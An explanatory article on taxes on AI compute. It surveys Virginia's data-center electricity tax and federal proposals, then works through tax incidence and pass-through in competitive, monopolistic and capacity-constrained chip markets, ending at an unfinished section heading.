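# Who Bears a Tax on AI Compute, and Whether It Slows the Largest Training Runs

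## What is a compute tax, and who would be sent the bill?

A compute tax is a levy whose size depends on AI chips, data-center capacity or computing time. Compute is the work that AI chips do, and the industry measures it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip use ("chip-hours") or dollars spent. A government could tax chips at customs, the electricity that data centers use, hourly rent for computing hardware, or the text that chatbot companies sell. Virginia enacted a compute tax on data centers' electricity use in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed several more compute taxes.

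Whoever pays the tax to the government has ways to recover the money from others. A data-center owner can charge its tenants more, an AI company can charge its customers more, and either can press its suppliers to accept less. So knowing who legally owes the tax is little help in predicting who ends up poorer, or whether the tax would slow the training of the largest AI models, as some people who worry about the pace of AI would like. Both depend on how the companies in the supply chain buy from and sell to one another.

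### The supply chain

The supply chain starts with the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips under contract for designers that have no fabrication plants of their own. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Nvidia, the largest designer, pays TSMC to make its chips and sells the finished product for well above what it paid. Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own data centers. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Dell then build the chips into servers and racks.

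Cloud providers buy or lease those servers, run them in data centers and rent out their use. The biggest companies, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, though Meta builds mainly for itself. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper from August 2026, puts hyperscalers' data-center spending for the year at roughly $700 billion. Smaller "neo-clouds" such as CoreWeave specialize in renting out AI chips. The building may have a different owner. The white paper describes deals in which a hyperscaler doesn't own the data center but commits, before construction starts, to lease all the servers in it for many years.

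The heaviest users of this hardware are the AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. They use compute for training and inference. In a training run, many thousands of chips work for weeks or months to produce a model, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. A training run brings in no revenue while it is under way, but most inference is done for paying customers.

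Labs sell both to the public and to firms that build products on their models, such as coding assistants or software for law offices. Those firms have their own customers. Every company in the chain also has shareholders and lenders, and a tax may reduce their investment returns.

Profits are very uneven along the supply chain. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn a great deal from selling the infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Some companies also occupy several links in the chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells them to the public, so much of its compute is never sold at a price that a tax collector could look up.

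### The company that remits and the people who lose

Suppose a city charges every café 10 cents for each cup of coffee it sells. The cup is the tax base, meaning what the city measures and taxes. The café owes the money by law, and economists call that legal duty the statutory incidence of the tax.

Now suppose the café raises its price from $4.00 to $4.07. Its customers cover 7 cents of the 10-cent tax, so the pass-through rate is 70%. The other 3 cents must come from the owner's profit, smaller pay rises for staff, or a lower price negotiated with the company that roasts the beans. The economic incidence is how the loss is divided after all the prices have adjusted. Someone who gives up coffee at $4.07 also loses a little, despite paying no tax. The café sells somewhat fewer cups too, which is a side effect if the city wanted to raise money but the goal if it wanted people to drink less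 coffee.

The AI supply chain works the same way, with more steps. If a cloud provider owes 10 cents on every chip-hour it rents out, a lab may pay part of the tax through higher rent, the lab's customers may pay part of the lab's share through higher prices, and Nvidia may absorb some by charging less for its next batch of chips. Congress can choose which company remits the tax, but it has much less say over how the burden is divided.

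### The tax in Virginia and the bills in Congress

Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, acted first. Its state Senate voted to end a sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment early, and months of budget talks followed. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the deal kept the existing tax breaks and added a capped tax on power use. The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years and covers electricity that a data center buys or generates itself, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*. A 100-megawatt data center running at full capacity all year would owe about $9.6 million.

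Virginia's tax is capped at $600 million a year. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry reaches the cap after about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, a steady draw of a little over 6 gigawatts. The state's sales-tax exemption for data centers runs to 2035 and costs roughly three times as much as the new tax can raise, so Virginia still gives data centers more than the tax takes from them. TaxProf Blog describes the package as essentially what the industry's lobbyists had asked for. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson 2026) counts 38 to 40 states that exempt data-center equipment or electricity from sales tax, so in many places a new compute tax would first offset an existing subsidy.

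Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, has proposed something similar nationally. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102), introduced in August, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to any data center with a capacity above 1 megawatt. The charge would have no cap or end date. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*), which implies about 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. The money would be split equally among five federal funds for land conservation, affordable housing, hazardous-waste cleanup, highways and energy-technology loan guarantees.

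The staff of Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a white paper on August 6 that proposes a gross receipts tax on data-center operators at a "low single-digit rate". The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the plan, explains that a gross receipts tax applies to a company's sales with no deduction for wages, materials or any other cost. Even a low rate can therefore take a large share of profit. An operator that keeps 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would lose a fifth of that profit to a 2% tax if it could not raise its prices at all.

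The Democratic staff generally define the operator as the party that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. Internet infrastructure and small in-house corporate IT departments would be exempt, as would small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler. Equipment from before 2024 would also be exempt, except at the largest companies. For example, if a data center holds $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. For the biggest operators and their biggest customers, a minimum figure based on costs would replace recorded sales that are too low.

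Wyden followed the white paper with draft legislative text on October 23. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026), confirms that the excise tax would fall on operators and fund help for workers, but gives no rate. The same package would deny data centers several tax breaks, including research credits and bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it.

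The main token-tax bill is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced with two colleagues on August 6. Tokens are the small units of text, often parts of words, that AI models process and AI companies commonly charge for. The bill would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever produces the larger sum. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is at 5% or below, and that both rise as unemployment rises. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the bill uses both measures because a company could otherwise shrink its tax by redefining what a token is.

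Other proposals resemble these but are not compute taxes. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers, which removes a benefit without adding a charge. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a 50% tax, paid in newly issued shares, that gives the government half of a company's equity. One way to count as an AI business under the Sanders bill is to develop or sell a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, but a company that meets this threshold owes the same half of its shares whether it trains one such model or twenty. In a May 2026 magazine article, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on data centers' energy use. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

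### What the tax collector would measure

Ramzanali's catalogue lists 34 taxes, of which ten concern data centers and only two concern chips. None of the headings is a charge on the operations in a training run, although that is closest to what someone worried about very large models would want to tax. The table sets out six candidate tax bases.

| Tax base | Who would remit | Real proposal or law | Stock or flow |
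|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales or imports | Seller or importer | The 25% US tariff on certain advanced chips | Additions to the stock |
| Data-center receipts | Data-center operator | Wyden's draft, at a low single-digit percentage | Flow |
| Electricity | Data-center operator | Virginia's tax (1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour); Salinas's bill (1 cent) | Flow |
| Rented chip-hours | Cloud provider | "Cloud computing tax" in Ramzanali's list | Flow |
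| Training operations above a threshold | AI lab | No bill charges per operation; Sanders's uses 10^25 operations to help decide who is an AI company | Flow |
| Tokens | AI company; for some open-weight models, the company that deploys them | Casar's bill, starting at 2% of token value | Flow |

The last row covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because there may be no seller of tokens to tax, Casar's bill taxes the company that uses the model, provided it does so to cut its workforce costs.

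The right-hand column follows the distinction between stocks and flows in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as all the chips a company owns. A flow is a quantity per period, such as the hours those chips run in a year or the tokens they produce. The same amount of tax can have quite different effects depending on whether it is charged on a stock or a flow. A 10% purchase tax on a hypothetical $30,000 chip that lasts four years would be $3,000, or about 8.6 cents for every hour in those four years. A buyer who ran the chip only half the time would still pay $3,000, but would owe about $1,500 under a tax of 8.6 cents per hour of use.

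A purchase tax and an hourly tax also differ in timing. A company pays a purchase tax once and owes no more tax however long it runs the chip. It owes nothing on chips it bought before the law took effect, whereas an hourly tax covers those older chips as soon as it takes effect.

Korinek and Lockwood want to raise revenue with as little damage to investment as possible. They class taxes on compute and robots as taxes on capital goods, the equipment that businesses use to make other things. While people are still the economy's main consumers, they argue, such taxes would distort investment, and a government would do better to tax AI services at the point of final use. They would therefore accept a tax on tokens that people consume for themselves, but not on tokens that businesses buy as an input. They see a larger role for compute taxes much later, in an economy where autonomous AI systems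 produce most of the value and also consume much of it. Casar's bill does not follow this advice, since it is aimed mainly at employers who buy AI.

Korinek and Lockwood also say that they leave out taxes meant to steer behavior, including taxes that would make developers account for the dangers of AI. They object to a compute tax because it discourages companies from building computing capacity. Someone who wants the largest training runs to come later would see that as a reason to support the tax.

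Virginia and Salinas use a specific tax, which is a fixed sum per unit, while Wyden and Casar use an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of a price or of sales. If next year's chips do twice as much computing per kilowatt-hour, a fixed-rate electricity tax will be half as large per operation. A tax on a percentage of receipts will instead rise and fall with what data centers charge.

### What the sponsors want, and who they say will pay

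Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people began debating which tax to adopt before anyone had settled what it was supposed to do. Supporters have roughly three goals. Some want to raise revenue, usually for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Others want data centers to pay for the strain they put on power supplies, water and neighborhoods. Some also want to slow AI itself.

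Most of the current bills aim to raise revenue and compensate for harm. Wyden's staff cite higher energy prices, drained local resources and upheaval at work, and ask the companies behind the building boom to contribute. The Virginia tax fits the compensation aim best. TaxProf Blog calls it Pigouvian, meaning that it makes people pay for harm their activity does to others. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should "slow down job loss" as well as pay for a jobs program. That would mean employers adopting AI less eagerly, which is a different goal from getting labs to train smaller models. Other bills in Congress aim to slow AI directly through a moratorium on building data centers.

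Slowing AI comes up more often as an objection to these taxes than as a goal. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development in the United States and push it to other countries, such as China (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Wyden's staff, by contrast, say their proposals "will not end data center development".

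The Democratic staff write that the burden would rest mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay", since hyperscalers make a huge share of the investment and rank among the world's most valuable companies. This is good evidence of who would remit the tax but weak evidence of who would ultimately bear it, because a rich company with eager customers can raise its prices as easily as a poor one, perhaps more easily. Warner was blunter about how a sponsor chooses whom to tax. According to Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining*, he had considered chipmakers, large AI developers and big users such as financial firms, and concluded that data centers were probably "the easiest place to extract the pound of flesh".

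Two of Rep. Greg Casar's arguments for the tax are in tension. His office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) promises that big AI companies will pay their fair share, and says the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel the tax advantage employers get when they automate work. But an employer choosing between a worker and an AI system responds to the system's price. If AI companies absorb the whole tax, that price does not change, and the employer has no new reason to keep the worker. The tax can save jobs this way only if AI companies pass at least part of it on to their customers.

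## What decides who bears a tax?

Whether a company can raise its price to recover a tax depends on how its buyers and competitors would respond. Buyers may cut back, and a company that raises its price alone loses business to competitors that don't. If the tax applies to every seller, a company has much less reason to worry about losing business to competitors, but its buyers may still cut back.

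### Many sellers of the same thing

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to a price, as the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. If the demand elasticity for rented chip-hours is 1.3, a 1% price rise leads buyers to rent 1.3% fewer hours. If the supply elasticity is 0.2, cloud providers offer 0.2% fewer hours when the amount they keep per hour falls by 1%.

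Suppose many providers rent out identical chips at $4.00 an hour, and the government charges 40 cents on each hour, or 10%. The pass-through rate decides how much of the 40 cents buyers pay, and the providers lose the rest. Buyers therefore cut their use by 1.3 × (pass-through rate) × 10%, and providers cut what they offer by 0.2 × (1 − pass-through rate) × 10%. Every hour rented is also an hour supplied, so the two cuts have to be equal. Solving for the pass-through rate gives 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1.3), which is about 13%. The general formula is:

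**pass-through rate = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

So the price rises by about 5 cents and providers absorb the other 35. They absorb so much because a supply elasticity of 0.2 applies to a period too short for them to change their plans. Their chips are already installed, and they do better renting them out for $3.65 than switching them off.

Given several years, providers can cancel data centers they would otherwise have built. If that raises the supply elasticity to 5, the pass-through rate becomes 5 ÷ 6.3, or about 79%, and the price rises by 32 cents. The tax then cuts chip-hours by 10.3%, six times the 1.7% cut under the low supply elasticity. In this simple market, then, the tax reduces the use of compute more when buyers bear a larger share of it.

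| Supply elasticity | Passed on if demand elasticity is 0.5 | Fall in chip-hours from a 10% tax | Passed on if demand elasticity is 1.3 | Fall in chip-hours from a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 1.4% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 3.3% | 43% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 91% | 4.5% | 79% | 10.3% |

These figures are approximations that work best for small taxes. The elasticities in the table are all assumptions, and there is little evidence on the real ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run demand elasticity for AI models is just above one, based on how customers chose among companies selling the same open-weight model. Customers switch sellers more readily than they give up AI, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic than that, at least in the short run. *Efficiency vs Demand in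 AI Electricity* (2026), which models future energy use, assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7 on the grounds that compute and electricity make up a small part of the value of AI services. Demand could well be more elastic over several years, since firms need time to build products around cheaper AI.

### When it matters who remits

The formula gives the same split whether the buyer or the seller sends the money to the government. With a supply elasticity of 5, a cloud provider that remits the 40 cents raises its posted price to $4.32 and keeps $3.92. If the AI lab owes the tax instead, it would rent fewer hours at $4.32 plus tax, so the posted price falls to $3.92. With the 40-cent tax, the lab's total cost is again $4.32.

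The engineer and economist Fleeming Jenkin worked out this result for competitive markets around 1871, and *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends it to monopolies and to markets with a few large sellers. The result assumes that prices can adjust, that the tax applies to the same transactions whoever remits it, and that everyone pays what they owe. None of these assumptions fully holds in the AI industry.

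Long contracts can determine who bears a new tax for years. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If a contract like that fixes the rent and has no clause about new taxes, whichever side is legally liable for the tax bears it until the contract ends. If the contract lets the provider add new taxes to the bill, the lab bears the tax from the day it takes effect.

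Exemptions also make the choice of taxpayer matter. A small local operator that Wyden's plan exempts could charge the same rent as its taxed rivals and keep the part they pay in tax. If the law instead taxed the companies that rent chips from operators and exempted universities, the universities would get the gain.

Some taxpayers can evade a tax more easily than others. A tax agency could audit a few chip designers far more closely than thousands of companies that rent servers, sometimes from abroad. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) name AI developers, companies that deploy AI and data-center owners as possible taxpayers. They say that governments choosing among them should weigh who would ultimately bear the tax against how easily it could be collected. They also warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest-tax jurisdiction,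 including overseas.

Some companies supply their own compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute. A tax on rented chip-hours would not cover whatever part of it they use for their own products and models, but a tax on data center electricity would. A rental tax would therefore give AI labs a reason to buy chips rather than rent them, and would cost an independent lab that rents its chips more than it cost Google DeepMind.

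### Sellers who set their own price

The competitive formula assumes that no seller is big enough to influence the price. Nvidia and the largest AI labs can influence it, so a different calculation applies to them.

Suppose a monopolist sells a service that costs it $2 a unit to supply, however many units it sells. At $10 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price brings in another million buyers, who take one unit each. Economists call this demand linear because its graph is a straight line. The monopolist earns the most by charging $6, at which it sells 4 million units for a profit of $16 million.

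Now the government charges $1 per unit, which raises the company's cost to $3. If it left the price at $6, it would earn $12 million. If it passed on the whole tax and charged $7, it would lose a million buyers and again earn $12 million. It earns the most, $12.25 million, by charging $6.50. With linear demand and a constant cost per unit, a monopolist always passes on half the tax.

In this example, the monopolist passes half the tax on to its customers but still loses more than the entire tax. The government collects $3.5 million, while the company loses $3.75 million in profit and its customers lose $1.9 million, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up. Weyl and Fabinger show that under a very small tax, a monopolist loses a dollar for each dollar the government raises, and buyers lose an additional amount equal to the pass-through rate, here 50 cents. The losses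 exceed the revenue because the monopolist was already restricting sales to keep its price up, and the tax eliminates still more sales to people who valued the service well above its $2 cost.

The one-half result depends on linear demand. When demand is linear, buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, which discourages the company from passing on the whole tax. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the company does best by marking up its costs by a fixed percentage, so that the price is cost × elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1). With an elasticity of 3, the company charges one and a half times its cost, so a $1 tax raises the price by $1.50. With an elasticity of 1.3, the same tax raises the price by $4.33.

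No AI company is a pure monopolist, and competition brings both results closer to 100%. Suppose identical companies each choose how much to supply, at a constant cost per unit. With linear demand, two companies pass on 67% of the tax, three pass on 75% and nine pass on 90%. With a constant elasticity of 1.3, three companies pass on about 134%. So with three companies and the same elasticity at today's price, pass-through could be 75% or 134%, depending on how buyers would respond to prices nobody has yet charged.

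Data on that are scarce, but Weyl and Fabinger expect lower pass-through for a practical product that saves every buyer about the same amount of money, and higher pass-through for a niche product that a few buyers value enormously. If what people will pay is proportional to their income, the distribution of high incomes in most countries implies that a monopolist selling to the rich would pass on between 150% and 300% of a tax. An AI model that tidies up everyone's emails is closer to the first kind of product, and one that helps a handful of drug companies find new medicines is closer to the second.

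*Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly* finds that a higher tax can raise sellers' profits in the short run. It studies companies that sell competing but different products and set their own prices, as AI labs do. These companies can pass on more than 100% of either a fixed tax or a percentage tax. Each would benefit if its rivals charged more, but they cannot legally agree to raise prices, and the tax pushes them all to raise prices at once. These results hold only for certain shapes of demand, so they may not apply to AI labs.

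*Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2021) corrects some of the formulas in Weyl and Fabinger's earlier article, which has the same main title. The corrections concern entry by outside competitors and charging different customers different prices, so they don't affect the results on taxes.

### A fixed sum or a percentage

In a competitive market, a fixed tax of 40 cents on a $4.00 chip-hour has the same effect as a percentage tax that comes to 40 cents. A monopolist responds to them differently. The monopolist in the earlier example charged $6 before the tax and $6.50 after a fixed tax of $1. A tax of about 14.8% of the price would raise the same $3.5 million, but the company would charge only $6.17. Under the percentage tax, about 14.8 cents of every extra dollar it charges goes to the government, so it gains less from raising the price.

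With the percentage tax, buyers pay less, the company keeps slightly more profit ($12.47 million instead of $12.25 million), and the government gets the same revenue. Delipalla and Keen showed in 1992 that this generally holds where a few companies dominate a market. Hamilton later derived it as a special case of a broader rule, under which companies are less likely to pass on more than 100% of a tax if the charge per unit responds strongly to the industry's output.

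The fixed tax works better for someone who wants less of the taxed activity. It cuts sales from 4 million units to 3.5 million, or 12.5%, while a percentage tax that raises the same revenue cuts them by only about 4%. By this reasoning, Wyden's tax, which is a percentage of receipts, would discourage computing less than a fixed charge per chip-hour that raised as much money, provided that the companies remitting it have real power over prices.

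The kind of tax also affects what people buy. A fixed charge of $3,000 per chip adds 30% to the price of a $10,000 chip but only 10% to the price of a $30,000 one, which would push buyers toward fewer, more powerful chips. Pittl, Mach and Schikuta (2025) make a similar point about rented servers in *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing*. A tax on a server's rental price treats all its features alike, while a fixed charge per unit of processing power gives customers a reason to rent servers with less processing power. A charge on memory or storage would likewise give them a reason to rent servers with less of either.

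### Following a tax down the supply chain

The simplest model of a taxed supply chain has one monopolist selling to another. Suppose a chipmaker sells to a cloud provider, which sells to the same customers as the company in the earlier example. The chipmaker's cost is $2 a unit, and the cloud provider's only cost is what it pays the chipmaker. Before the tax, the chipmaker charges $6 and the cloud provider charges $8.

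A $1 tax on the chipmaker raises its price by 50 cents, to $6.50. The cloud provider passes on half of that increase, so the price customers pay rises by 25 cents, a quarter of the tax, to $8.25. If the cloud provider remits the tax instead, the chipmaker has to cut its price from $6 to $5.50, and customers still pay $8.25. The government collects $1.75 million, while the chipmaker, the cloud provider and the customers together lose about $3.3 million.

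Critics of compute taxes often argue that the burden grows along the supply chain. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says that taxes on chips, power and data centers "pyramid through downstream products", so the total tax depends on how many stages a product goes through. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares a compute tax to a 10% tariff on imported car parts, which he says becomes a 30% tax on the finished car, though he allows that compute may be a less extreme case.

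The burden can grow in dollar terms. If final demand has a constant elasticity of 3, each of the two monopolists marks up its costs by half, and a $1 tax on the chipmaker adds $2.25 to the final price. But the final price was already 2.25 times the chipmaker's cost, so a 10% increase in that cost raises the final price by 10%. To turn 10% into 30%, the government would have to collect the tax more than once, for example each time a part crosses a border, or the companies would have to raise their percentage markups. Repeated collection is a real risk with a gross receipts tax, because one data-center operator may rent capacity from another and both may owe tax on their sales.

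A real supply chain has more stages, and each may pass on a different share of a cost increase. Suppose the government charges the chipmaker $100 per chip, and the chipmaker passes on 60% of any cost increase, the cloud provider 90% and the AI lab 50%. These rates are invented to illustrate how the tax is split among them and their customers.

| Who | Rise in costs | Passed on | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
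| Chipmaker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Cloud provider | $60 | $54 | $6 |
| AI lab | $54 | $27 | $27 |
| The lab's customers | $27 | – | $27 |

The chipmaker bears 40% of the tax. The cloud provider bears only 6%, although it stands in the middle of the chain. The remaining 54% reaches the lab, which passes half of it on to its customers, so the lab and its customers each bear 27%.

Calculations like this help show which company's behavior matters most, but they can mislead badly. Suppose the government charged the same $100 to the cloud provider instead. At the same pass-through rates, the provider would bear $10, the lab $45, the customers $45, and the chipmaker nothing. Yet moving the tax from one company to the next shouldn't change who bears it if prices are free to adjust. The calculation is wrong because it assumes the tax can be passed only toward the customer. A taxed cloud provider would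 want fewer chips at the old price, so the chipmaker would have to lower its price and would bear part of the tax too.

The sum also counts only price changes, not the profit that companies lose on sales they no longer make. That is why its four shares add up to exactly 100%, while the losses in the two-monopolist example came to nearly twice the revenue. The rates also depend on one another. Weyl and Fabinger show that the price a supplier can charge depends on how much the companies further down the chain would pass on, so if competition among AI labs intensified, the chipmaker's 60% would probably change too. Finally, the lab's 50% assumes that all its compute is a cost of serving customers. A training run costs the same however many customers the lab later serves, so its cost affects prices less directly.

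Such a table can't show anyone gaining from a tax, because a chain sum that starts with positive pass-through rates below 100% can never give anyone a negative share. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models one AI company whose two business customers adapt its model for a particular field, such as law, and compete with each other. When compute gets cheaper, the AI company's profits and the benefits to consumers both rise, but the two business customers may earn less, probably because each can improve its product more easily and they compete away the gains. A tax would have the opposite effect, so it might leave those two firms better off while the AI company and consumers lose.

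### When there are no more chips to sell

So far, we have assumed that sellers can adjust how much they supply. Suppose instead that chipmakers can produce at most 100,000 chips this year. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, and buyers want exactly 100,000 of them at a price of $30,000. The extra $20,000 per chip is scarcity rent, which a seller earns above the cost of supply because capacity cannot expand quickly.

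A tax of $5,000 on every chip would leave the price at $30,000. If sellers raised it to $35,000, some buyers would drop out and chips would go unsold, so competing sellers would undercut one another until the price was back at $30,000. Each seller would still make $15,000 on a chip that cost $10,000, so it would keep producing all it could. The number of chips would stay the same, and the whole tax would come out of scarcity rent. The same holds for any tax up to $20,000. Above that, producing at full capacity would be unprofitable, and the price would begin to rise. A government could therefore raise a lot of money from a tax below $20,000 per chip, but the tax would not slow anything down.

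A monopolist at its capacity limit also absorbs a small tax without raising its price, but it starts raising the price at a lower tax than competing sellers would. Suppose the company from the earlier example, with a cost of $2 a unit, can supply only 3 million units instead of the 4 million it would like to sell. It charges $7. A $1 tax reduces the number it would like to sell to 3.5 million, which is still more than it can supply, so the price stays at $7. Once the tax exceeds $2, the company wants to sell fewer than 3 million units, and it passes on half of each further dollar. If many competing sellers had shared the same 3 million units, they would have absorbed up to $5 a unit before the price rose.

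The tax must also be uniform for this to work. If the United States taxes AI chips and other countries don't, chipmakers will send more chips abroad until they make the same amount per chip, after tax, in both places. American buyers then pay more, and they bear nearly the whole tax if the extra chips barely lower prices abroad. A tax on chips used for training would likewise shift some of them to inference, even if the total number of chips stayed the same.

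CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that a 25% US tariff on chips and on products containing them, such as servers, would amount to a 15.6% tax on every dollar of American data-center investment. It assumes that buyers would pay close to 100% of the tariff because the supply chain is highly concentrated and the United States lacks domestic alternatives. Those reasons are not enough, because a concentrated industry may pass on half of a tax or more than all of it, and if chipmakers are short of capacity everywhere, a uniform tax would come out of their profits. A better argument for CCIA's assumption is that the tariff would apply only to the United States, so chipmakers could sell elsewhere.

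Capacity limits are temporary. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, describes compute as finite in the short run, with the price of on-demand rental adjusting to match demand to the available supply. A tax on scarcity rent makes it less profitable to build the next chip factory or data center. If that leads companies to build less, compute will be scarcer and more expensive in a few years than it would have been without the tax. The tax would then slow training after a delay, by an amount that depends on how much of the rent companies needed to justify building.

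Finally, sellers don't always charge as much as a shortage would allow. Suppose the chipmaker had been charging $25,000 and rationing its chips when it could have sold all 100,000 at $30,000. It might do this to keep its customers loyal or to avoid attention from competition authorities. After a $5,000 tax, it could charge $30,000, attribute the increase to the tax, and still sell every chip. It would keep $25,000 per chip, as before, and the buyers who used to get chips at the lower price would pay the entire tax. The chipmaker could also leave its price at $25,000 and absorb the tax itself, so pass-through could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on why it had held the price down.

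In either case the industry still makes and sells 100,000 chips, so even full pass-through would not reduce the amount of computing. But it could change who gets the chips. At $30,000 the chipmaker would no longer need to ration them, and they would go to the buyers willing to pay most. If those buyers include the labs planning the largest training runs, the tax could leave those labs with more chips than before.

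## Would chipmakers absorb a tax on AI chips?

Chipmakers could afford to absorb a large tax. Nvidia and its main suppliers earn exceptional profits on AI chips and can't change their output much within a year. Sellers in that position usually bear most of a tax. But Nvidia may be charging less than the shortage would allow. If so, it could raise prices after a tax and still sell everything it makes.

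### The profit on each chip

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, with 74.8% left after the direct costs of what it sold (its gross margin). At that margin, a product that sells for $40,000 costs Nvidia about $10,000 to supply. Data-center products brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. If Nvidia had left its prices unchanged, a 10% tax on those sales would have cost it $10.8 billion, and a 25% tax would have cost $26.9 billion. Its operating income, which is what remains after research and other running costs, was $77.5 billion, so it would still have made about $50 billion that quarter after absorbing the 25% tax.

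Its suppliers also earn high margins. TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026 and forecast about 66% for the third (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Memory makers used to earn much less, but Micron reported a gross margin of 56% for the quarter to November 2025 and forecast about 67% for the next one. SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 58% for the last quarter of 2025, before the full effect of the 2026 memory shortage.

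So part of Nvidia's $10,000 cost is profit for somebody else. If its suppliers kept 60 cents of every dollar Nvidia paid them, the whole chain would make a gross profit of $36,000 on a $40,000 product. (The 60% is a guess. Companies that assemble servers or make cables and cooling equipment earn far less.)

Only part of that profit is scarcity rent, the part a government could take without reducing supply. Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research and development in the year to January 2026, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. A tax that took the entire margin would leave nothing to pay for the next chip design or factory, but a 10% tax would take far less.

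### Why output is slow to change

An AI chip requires three inputs that are hard to produce. TSMC makes the processor on its most advanced production lines. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging, most of which TSMC also does, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base. A shortage of any one of the three limits the number of finished chips, so doubling the supply of memory would not produce more chips if the packaging lines were already full.

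Adding capacity takes a long time. Nvidia says manufacturing lead times for some of its products have exceeded twelve months, and that it sometimes pays premiums and deposits to reserve future supply. Those lead times are for existing factories, and new ones take years to build. According to S&P Global (2026), TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, to speed up investment in its newest manufacturing process and in packaging. Much of that spending will not produce chips until 2027 or later.

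Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. Nvidia's cost of sales in the latest quarter was about $29 billion, so these commitments would cover more than three years at that pace, though Nvidia is growing fast and will use them up sooner. Nvidia cannot cancel some of these orders. If every government taxed AI chips from next month, it would still have to pay for much of what it had ordered, and it would rather keep $36,000 from a $40,000 sale than leave the chip unsold.

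Nvidia's suppliers would eventually share the loss, because Nvidia would bid less for their capacity once it earned less on each chip. How much each supplier lost would depend on what else it could sell. If AI customers offered too little, memory makers could use much of the same equipment to make ordinary memory for phones and computers, and TSMC could sell its advanced production to phone companies. Advanced packaging lines have fewer other uses, so their owner would have to accept a lower price or leave them idle. A heavy tax could shift some memory and processor production to other products within months, so the supply of AI chips isn't completely fixed even in the short run.

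### Has Nvidia been charging too little?

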